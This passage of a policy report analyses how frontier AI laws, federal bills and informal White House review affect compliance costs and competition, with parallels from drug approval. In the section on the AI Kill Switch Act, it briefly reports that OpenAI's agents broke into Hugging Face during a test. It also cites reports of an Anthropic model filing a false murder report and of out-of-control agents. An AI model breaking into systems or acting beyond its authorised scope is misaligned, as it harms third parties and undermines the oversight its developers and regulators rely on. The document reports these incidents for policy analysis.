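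In return, brand-name companies could recover up to five years of patent protection to make up for time lost in testing and review. Even so, generics grew from 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 to 43% in 1996, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and now account for about 90%. States also contributed to this growth by beginning to let pharmacists substitute generics for branded drugs. Brand-name companies later delayed competition, for example by paying generic manufacturers to postpone their products.

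### Burdens, access and scale

Keeping GDPR records or hiring a compliance officer costs a small firm money without giving it anything to sell. Registering a modem or testing a generic drug also costs money, but it gives the firm access to customers it could not otherwise reach. Some laws both impose compliance costs and help firms reach customers. The GDPR, for example, lets people move their data from one company to another, which should make it easier for them to try a new one, but the Polish students put no value on that right.

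A government can also reduce a burden by scaling it to the size of the firm, which the GDPR does only partly. Its maximum fine is proportional to revenue for companies with sales above €500 million. For smaller companies it is €20 million, four times the annual sales of a firm that sells €5 million. In practice, regulators have been gentler on small firms. Johnson reports that most of the fines made public by September 2022 were €10,000 or less, and that the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

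The EU has since tried to help growing firms. European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies* warns of a "cliff-edge", where a firm's duties suddenly multiply as it outgrows an exemption, much as they did for American banks at $10 billion. Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* reported that EU negotiators agreed in June 2026 to extend small firms' relief from GDPR record-keeping to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either turnover below €200 million or assets below €172 million. Companies that outgrow the new limits will still face a sudden increase in duties. National governments agreed their position on a broader simplification of data protection rules in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

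These findings apply only loosely to frontier AI developers. The GDPR affected millions of organisations, most of them small, while a frontier safety law might cover half a dozen companies that each spend billions. Paperwork that closes a small app developer would hardly matter to companies of that size. Economists also couldn't repeat these studies on so few firms, because a single bankruptcy or new competitor would greatly change the results.

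The evidence is more relevant to the start-ups around the frontier. The website studies suggest that these firms could lose customers even if they were exempt from every rule. If a law made hospitals and banks responsible for the AI models they used, they might choose Anthropic or OpenAI over a little-known supplier, just as websites kept Google.

Opening access would also work differently in AI. Bell's patents were public documents, but leading AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so free patent licences would teach a competitor little. A government could instead make a developer share its models. On the evidence from Bell, that would probably help firms in other industries that build on AI more than it would help challengers, because the leaders would still have the customers and the computing power. The generic-drug approach would suit a firm that made small changes to an open-weight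 model, because it could rely on some of the original developer's safety tests, but a company that trained a model from scratch would have no earlier results to use.

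## Who frontier AI laws cover and what compliance costs

Frontier AI laws cover far fewer companies than the GDPR, because nearly all of them apply only above a compute threshold and most add a test based on revenue or spending. The burden on entrants depends on where legislators set the thresholds and what the laws require of companies above them.

### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models a year later.

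| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Main documents | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Technical documentation, risk assessment, copyright policy and summary of training data |
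| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |

In a safety framework under SB 53, a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers choose their own methods but must then follow them, so the law makes their promises enforceable. Compliance costs least for companies that had already published such promises, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had.

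Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue has lighter duties even if it trains a model above the compute threshold. It must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains only models below the threshold has no duties. SB 53 therefore seems unlikely to do much damage to small firms.

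New York's law will add little to the cost of compliance, because a developer that has prepared for one state can reuse most of its documents in the other. Like California's law, New York's, as published on the State Senate website, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such safety frameworks. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Tam notes in *United States*.

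The fines favour big companies more than the paperwork does. A $1 million fine equals less than eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, and more than 17 hours for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. But a 3% fine under the EU's rules could cost Anthropic about $2 billion.

The EU's law is also the most likely of the three to cover a new entrant, because its compute threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, but doing so also takes time and expertise.

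A law can also cost a developer little because it requires little. A company could satisfy a weak framework requirement with vague promises that protect nobody. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

### Three federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier developers. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July, and Trahan announced a revised version in November. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares the three proposals.

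| Bill | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for two richer groups (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Department, for a dangerous model | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE | Developers of frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary, if the risk is unacceptable | Stronger state laws survive |
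| MONITOR | Developers of advanced models | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Department, which must approve a model before release | Stronger state laws survive |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives larger developers more duties. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a private verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. Scott Franklin, a Republican who supports the bill, says it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan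 FRONTIER Act*).

The spending test makes that claim believable. A $10 million audit would equal 1% of the $1 billion minimum that a large developer must have spent on AI. But a company has to meet both tests to count as large. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on AI and sold nothing would be exempt from the audits, even if it used a dangerous model in its own research.

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it requires the least of developers, but its fines could be heavier than California's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the July version's maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

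Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before it went on sale, and the model would have to meet official safety standards. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of automated research.

The limit's effect on competition would depend on whether it applied to every developer or only to the leader, as with Amodei's waiting period. The three sponsors can fairly say that the bill restrains the biggest companies, but it might not help anyone overtake them.

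Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, although the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem.

MONITOR is a licensing law, and its effect on entrants would depend mostly on how long approval took. For example, a 60-day wait would cost a start-up that spends $20 million a month and has one model to sell $40 million, four times as much as a $10 million compliance bill. An established developer would also lose money, but it could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

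### Who would do the testing

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, uses bridge inspections to illustrate the danger. If only three firms could inspect bridges and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would effectively ban new bridges. A nine-month delay would cost the start-up above $180 million.

This worry applies more to MONITOR than to FRONTIER. MONITOR relies on private verifiers and forbids release without approval, so a shortage of verifiers could delay releases by every developer the law covered. As the newsletter acknowledges, FRONTIER's July text would require only the very large developers to hire verifiers. The Government Accountability Office would also check every year whether there were enough verifiers.

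Government testing would avoid the need to build a new industry of private testing firms. In its June review of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might test them faster and more independently than new private firms could. It also warned that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with new releases. A similar shortage of inspectors shut small meat packers out of interstate trade after 1906.

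State laws could add to developers' compliance work. Trahan's revised FRONTIER would keep stronger state laws "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). SAFE's sponsors also call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A developer might then answer to a federal regulator and to several states with strict laws. If the states kept SB 53's revenue threshold, large companies would bear nearly all of the extra cost.

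### What compliance adds to the cost of a model

The best-known estimates of what AI rules cost concern a different part of the EU AI Act, the rules for AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the think tank CEPS and its partners estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, used the study to calculate that a small company with one AI system covered by these rules could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. CEPS researchers replied that this calculation treated the worst case as normal, since many companies already had some of the required procedures.

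Those figures do not apply to frontier developers, which have fewer forms to complete but need higher-paid staff. The $10 million used in this report's examples would pay for 25 specialists at $400,000 each. That is probably more than developers need to prepare the documents SB 53 requires, but it might not cover SAFE's testing if developers had to pay for it.

How much $10 million matters depends on what the model costs. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

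10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

At $2 a chip-hour, the training run costs about $140 million, so compliance adds about 7%. The company must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. If those double the cost of the project, compliance adds less than 4%.

Compliance is an even smaller share of the cost for a developer at the frontier. On the same assumptions, training a model with 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion, and compliance would add about $10 million, or 0.7%. That is unlikely to deter an investor willing to risk $1.4 billion on a new developer. It also supports the expert who told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

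But the argument gets weaker if legislators leave the threshold alone while computing gets cheaper. If the price falls by 30% a year, the $140 million run will cost about $23 million after five years, and $10 million of compliance will add more than 40% to that. A law written for a handful of rich companies would then cover firms with budgets of a few tens of millions of dollars. If the price fell by only 15% a year, the run would cost about $62 million and compliance would add 16%. Prices don't always fall smoothly, as Anthropic's expensive short-notice purchases in 2026 showed.

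The EU's threshold already produces this result. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so a $10 million compliance bill would add more than 70%. Relative to training cost, that is about ten times the burden on a developer at the American threshold. Small developers can probably comply for much less than $10 million, since the code of practice allows them simpler procedures.

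As computing gets cheaper, more small firms can afford to train models that frontier AI laws cover. A revenue test like SB 53's largely solves this problem, because it exempts small firms from the main duties no matter how little their models cost to train.

The point about capital costs also does not apply to the delay or refusal of a licence. A company with $1 billion can easily pay for an audit, but it cannot recover six months spent waiting for a licence. High capital costs make such a delay worse, because the company must keep paying for expensive staff and rented chips whether or not it has anything to sell.

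### Rules designed to spare smaller developers

Legislators can keep a compute threshold current by telling an official to update it. FRONTIER's July text allows the new regulator to raise its thresholds and requires a review at least every two years, with any change taking effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The European Commission can also change the EU's threshold. But training methods improve along with chips, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2031 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026. Raising the threshold would protect small firms but exempt more dangerous models. Every developer just above the threshold would also have a reason to lobby the regulator before each review.

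When a threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If prices fell 30% a year for five years, it would buy more than 4 × 10^26. Small firms would stay exempt without a change in the law, but so would a firm that found a way to train a dangerous system for less than $100 million.

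The same bill shows that a law can cover the right company but still exclude the incidents it is meant to address. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Yet the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

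How a law defines an incident also affects compliance costs. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, counted some events in which nobody was hurt, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act generally do not. Developers would have had to file more reports under the draft, but the government would have learned about near misses before a disaster occurred.

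Another approach is to scale duties to revenue, as both FRONTIER and the state laws do. Companies may then try to stay just below a threshold, as some American banks apparently did at $10 billion in assets. They have little reason to do so when the threshold is high compared with the cost of crossing it. If compliance costs $10 million, that is only 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $5 billion, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid it. The more serious objection is that a thief or a careless researcher can misuse a model that has never earned any revenue.

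### Liability in place of audits

Under the liability rules that Erickson and Sacks prefer, a company that harms nobody would pay nothing to comply. SAFE would apply part of this idea by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A rich developer would face an expected cost of $10 million, so it would be willing to spend $5 million to remove the danger. A start-up with $30 million in assets can lose at most $30 million, so its expected cost is only $300,000 and it would save money by leaving the danger alone. Liability would favour the small company in this case, but only because victims would bear most of the losses it caused.

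Congress could require every developer to carry liability insurance. Small firms would then have to pay for their risks in advance, which would restore their incentive to be careful but also the entry cost that liability was supposed to avoid. Insurers would probably want to inspect the models too, so developers would still face audits.

Courts would also need a definition of reasonable care. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that liability for severe harm would give the other duties in OpenAI's plan real consequences, but that turning a general principle into a workable standard would be the hardest part. Until courts had decided several cases, a start-up could not know how much safety work was enough, while a large company could afford to do more than the law required.

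### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed that governments should license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate. Private regulators would work out how to achieve them, and each developer would have to hire one. Because the regulators would compete for customers, they would have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, which should help small developers most.

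FRONTIER's verification system resembles this plan. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for independent verification, supports the bill because it would license competing verifiers without writing one testing method into law. Fathom also supports the power to revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

Competition among verifiers could make them too lenient. A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one, as banks before 2008 could take their mortgage securities to whichever credit-rating agency gave the best grade. Because there are only a few very large developers, a verifier that lost Anthropic or OpenAI as a client might lose a third of its income. Lenient verifiers are also hard to spot because catastrophes are rare, and one could go ten years without a disaster. The government could reduce the temptation by assigning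 verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a levy on revenue, but they would then have less reason to compete on price.

Dean Ball's 2025 framework makes private regulation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers that met them would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If the government revoked a private body's licence for negligence, the developers it had certified would lose their protection too. Ball hoped this would give both the private bodies and the developers a strong reason to take the standards seriously.

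The shield from lawsuits would be worth far more to a market leader than to a start-up. Suppose misuse would otherwise cost every developer 1% of its revenue in damages, and certification costs $10 million. Anthropic would save about $680 million a year, so it would join. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would save only $500,000, so it would stay out and remain exposed to lawsuits. Hospitals and banks might then refuse to buy from it. A cheaper certificate for small developers would reduce this disadvantage, but victims of misuse would still lose their right to compensation from any certified company.

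### Open-weight developers

Because nobody can recall or monitor every copy of a published model, open-weight developers can meet some legal duties but not others.

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and a report on each model | Yes |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Yes |
| Report incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Keep the weights secure | Only until release |
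| Stop a model that proves dangerous | Only on its own computers |

California's SB 53 mostly imposes duties that open-weight developers can meet. The EU AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation requirements, but the exemption doesn't cover the largest models, those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

The emergency powers in the federal bills are the main difficulty. If the commerce secretary ordered Meta to halt a published model, Meta could stop offering it but could not delete the copies on thousands of other computers. A court would have to decide whether withdrawing the model counted as obeying the order. Legislators could settle this in advance by requiring developers to stop only the copies they control.

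That would be fair to Meta, but it would leave the dangerous copies running. The best opportunity to prevent harm is before publication, which is a good safety reason to test open models more strictly than closed ones. Testers would need to check what a model could do with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. Closed developers would profit from such a rule whenever it delayed a cheap open competitor, but the rule could still be justified if testers looked for real dangers and published the results.

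Liability is even harder to apply to open models. If a hobbyist retrains one and it attacks a company's network, the original developer may have been reckless to release it, or may have had no way to foresee the change. Making the developer pay in every case could stop any company with assets worth suing for from publishing its models openly. But if developers never had to pay, they could escape responsibility for a dangerous model by giving the weights away.

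The way laws count computation creates a separate risk for start-ups that adapt open models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts both "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. On a strict reading, a company that spent $50,000 adapting someone else's model could become a frontier developer if the original took more than 10^26 operations to train. The revenue and spending tests would keep it out of FRONTIER's upper groups, but it might still have to report incidents. The June draft avoided this for the smallest firms because, as FPF noted, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as even an ordinary frontier developer. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original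 computation.

American rules would also restrict Meta more than they would the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models. A Chinese developer with no American offices could ignore a fine, and Americans could still download its weights. A rule too strict for Meta to meet might therefore reduce the number of open models made in the United States without making open models harder for American start-ups to get.

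## Government review of models before release

In 2026 the Trump administration began to influence when Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest models and which customers could use them. Congress had passed no law setting up a review system, so officials relied on requests, export controls and voluntary agreements. This gave them a great deal of discretion, which might help the leading developers, because they have the best access to officials, or hurt them, because officials worry most about the leaders' models.

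### From Mythos to the White House accord

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic soon proposed adding about 70 more. The White House objected on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some officials also feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) reported in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that an official confirmed the objection on 29 April.

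Anthropic complied, although no law required it to, and the delay lasted about five weeks. On 2 June the company added roughly 150 organisations, twice as many as it had first proposed, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold of hacking ability, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether their model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft asked for 90 days,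 but industry representatives argued that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for a new model. The White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, as the law firm King & Spalding recorded in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

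Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the method, which found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

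The government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). His statement is hard to reconcile with the White House's denial.

While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, a source told CNN on 25 June. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo described in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed to the limits, but Altman said he did not want this arrangement long term. *The White House is now deciding who gets access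 to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's sources as saying that by July the government also had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House still described participation as "voluntary".

At the start of August, officials finished the framework required by the June order. They described it to the leading companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from testing too, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests,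 sources say* (*The Straits Times*). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and it remained secret in mid-October.

On 29 September six company heads and executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they accepted:

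- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", whereas David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

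In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* On 10 October the force told companies to report any incident involving an out-of-control agent immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Officials met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates for parts of the accord. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date.

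### Why critics call it licensing

No American law requires developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model, but several policy researchers who disagree about how much to regulate AI think the government now has much the same power in practice. The liberal think tank Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the August framework was "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) used the same description in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, had already called the treatment of Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported.

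Their argument depends on what happens to a company that refuses to take part. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day, and a 30-day review would delay $300 million of sales. If the company skips the review, officials might later force it to withdraw the model for 60 days, which would cost it $600 million in sales and perhaps another $200 million from customers who leave for good. The company does better to accept the review if it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal is above 37.5% ($300 million divided by $800 million). After June, Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to take that chance seriously. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

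When Lutnick lifted the export controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and later models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. A company that makes such a promise to get a ban lifted is in a weak position to refuse later requests.

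The licensing label still exaggerates the government's control in some ways. A licensing law would require every covered developer to get permission, whereas a company can now lawfully release a model without asking. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to join. But a licensing law would also give companies published criteria, a deadline and a decision they could challenge in court. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the Fable episode had left him with "no actual policy to criticize". The MONITOR bill would legally require approval, which would at least make the rules visible.

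### Who gains from informal decisions

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, has argued that informal, arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders and well-connected companies. The blogger thezvi summarised this argument in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* and added that such decisions prevent planning and invite corruption. After the export controls, Chilson said the government "should not hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head", according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

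When rules are unwritten, companies have to find out from officials what is required, which gives an advantage to large developers with staff in Washington who can ask. Officials explained the August framework to the leading companies in person, for example, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing could struggle to decide whether to opt in. A new developer can ask the government whether its model is above the threshold, but it can't look up the threshold when planning the model or explain the rules to an investor.

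Even if Chilson is right, the best-connected companies may dislike government review. They may lose sales to a delay, but lose less than a rival that cannot get a meeting with officials. Altman spoke to officials regularly but still had to accept limits on GPT-5.6. He wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Access to officials also helps only companies those officials like. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and the administration had criticised the company for its ties to groups that want strict regulation. Juan Londoño of the free-market Cato Institute warned of "potential weaponization" against firms in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access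 to frontier models*. Anthropic received the harshest treatment of any developer in June, which fits his warning. But Anthropic had also just released a model that worried the government, and OpenAI, which had friendlier relations with the administration, faced restrictions within two weeks on a model officials considered about as capable. Politics may explain why Anthropic got an export ban and OpenAI a request, but it doesn't explain why officials intervened at all.

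Competitors could also exploit this system. Techdirt reported that Amazon had told the government about the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Amazon had a possible commercial motive because it develops its own models. But it is also one of Anthropic's biggest investors and would lose money if Anthropic did badly, so a sincere security concern is the more likely explanation. A rival with no stake in Anthropic would have had more to gain from the same report, and an accused company has little protection when the government publishes no standard of evidence.

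### How an honest regulator can favour familiar firms

Established developers could gain from review even if every official were impartial. Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows how, using a mathematical model based on drug approval. The model's regulator takes no bribes and favours no company. It wants to avoid approving a harmful product, because an approval is hard to reverse and a disaster would ruin its reputation, but patients and companies put pressure on it if it waits too long. Evidence about the product arrives gradually, and the regulator approves the product when further evidence would no longer be worth the delay.

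A regulator's experience with a firm can shorten its review of the firm's next model. Suppose a regulator approves an AI model when it is at least 99% sure that the model is safe. A clean week of testing is three times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so each clean week triples the odds that the model is safe. The regulator has reviewed a leading developer many times and starts 90% confident that the developer's new model is safe, or odds of 9 to 1. Three clean weeks raise the odds to 243 to 1, or 99.6%. The regulator knows nothing about a newcomer, so it starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and needs five clean weeks to reach the same level.

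Both models may be equally safe, yet the newcomer waits two weeks longer. If it spends $20 million a month, the extra wait costs it about $9 million. The difference in review times might look like favouritism, although the regulator applied the same 99% standard to both companies.

Carpenter's model also predicts that the first drug for a disease will usually be approved faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better, because patients with no alternative press harder for a decision. Carpenter and colleagues later found this pattern in the approval times of American drugs. For Mythos, being first had the opposite effect. Companies were eager to use it for defence, but officials were especially cautious because its abilities were new and they had no earlier case to learn from.

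That experience can help followers, because a regulator learns about kinds of product as well as about firms. If Mythos spends six months in use without a disaster, officials may worry less about the next model with similar abilities, whoever makes it. In the example, if that record raised the regulator's initial confidence in the newcomer's model from 50% to 75%, the newcomer would wait four weeks instead of five. The newcomer would benefit from what the regulator learned by reviewing the leader's model, just as followers benefit from imitating research the leader paid for.

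Carpenter's theory assumes that an agency retains what it has learned, which the American testing centre, CAISI, may not do. CAISI has about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some people hope that this closeness to the president will bring the centre more money. But if experts keep leaving, the government's confidence in a company will depend less on test results and more on personal relationships, as Chilson feared.

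### Drug approval after 1962

Before the June order ruled out licensing, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration is the best-studied regulator that reviews products before sale.

Under a 1938 law, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within a set period, initially 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, began holding back the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for FDA approval before selling it.

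Sam Peltzman estimated the effect of this change in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 42 drugs with new active ingredients reached the American market each year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared under the old law. His prediction was close to the earlier average, so he attributed nearly all of the fall to the new law. After allowing for money saved on ineffective drugs, he calculated that the loss of new drugs hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

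Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling around 1959, before the law passed. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this explanation in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its former level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law halved research productivity, and something else caused the rest of the fall.

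Britain is an imperfect comparison because it began reviewing drugs in 1964, and its review may have discouraged some research too. At first, manufacturers voluntarily promised not to sell a new drug until a government committee had cleared it, much as American AI developers now accept review although no law requires it. Compulsory licences replaced this arrangement in 1971, when the Medicines Act of 1968 came into force.

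Counting drugs also treats the loss of a useless pill as equal to the loss of a lifesaving one. Expert panels reviewed more than 3,400 products that had entered the American market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had found over 1,000 of them ineffective. Many were combinations or copies of older drugs, so they do not match one-to-one with the new ingredients Peltzman counted. Many of the ineffective products had been on sale for years, so Peltzman seems optimistic in thinking that doctors would soon have stopped prescribing most such drugs anyway.

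Thomas later found, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), that stricter FDA rules badly reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. Large companies' productivity fell too, but they had fewer competitors, and the resulting increase in sales more than made up for the loss. This is probably the closest historical parallel to what critics expect from AI licensing, and it fits Salop and Scheffman's theory.

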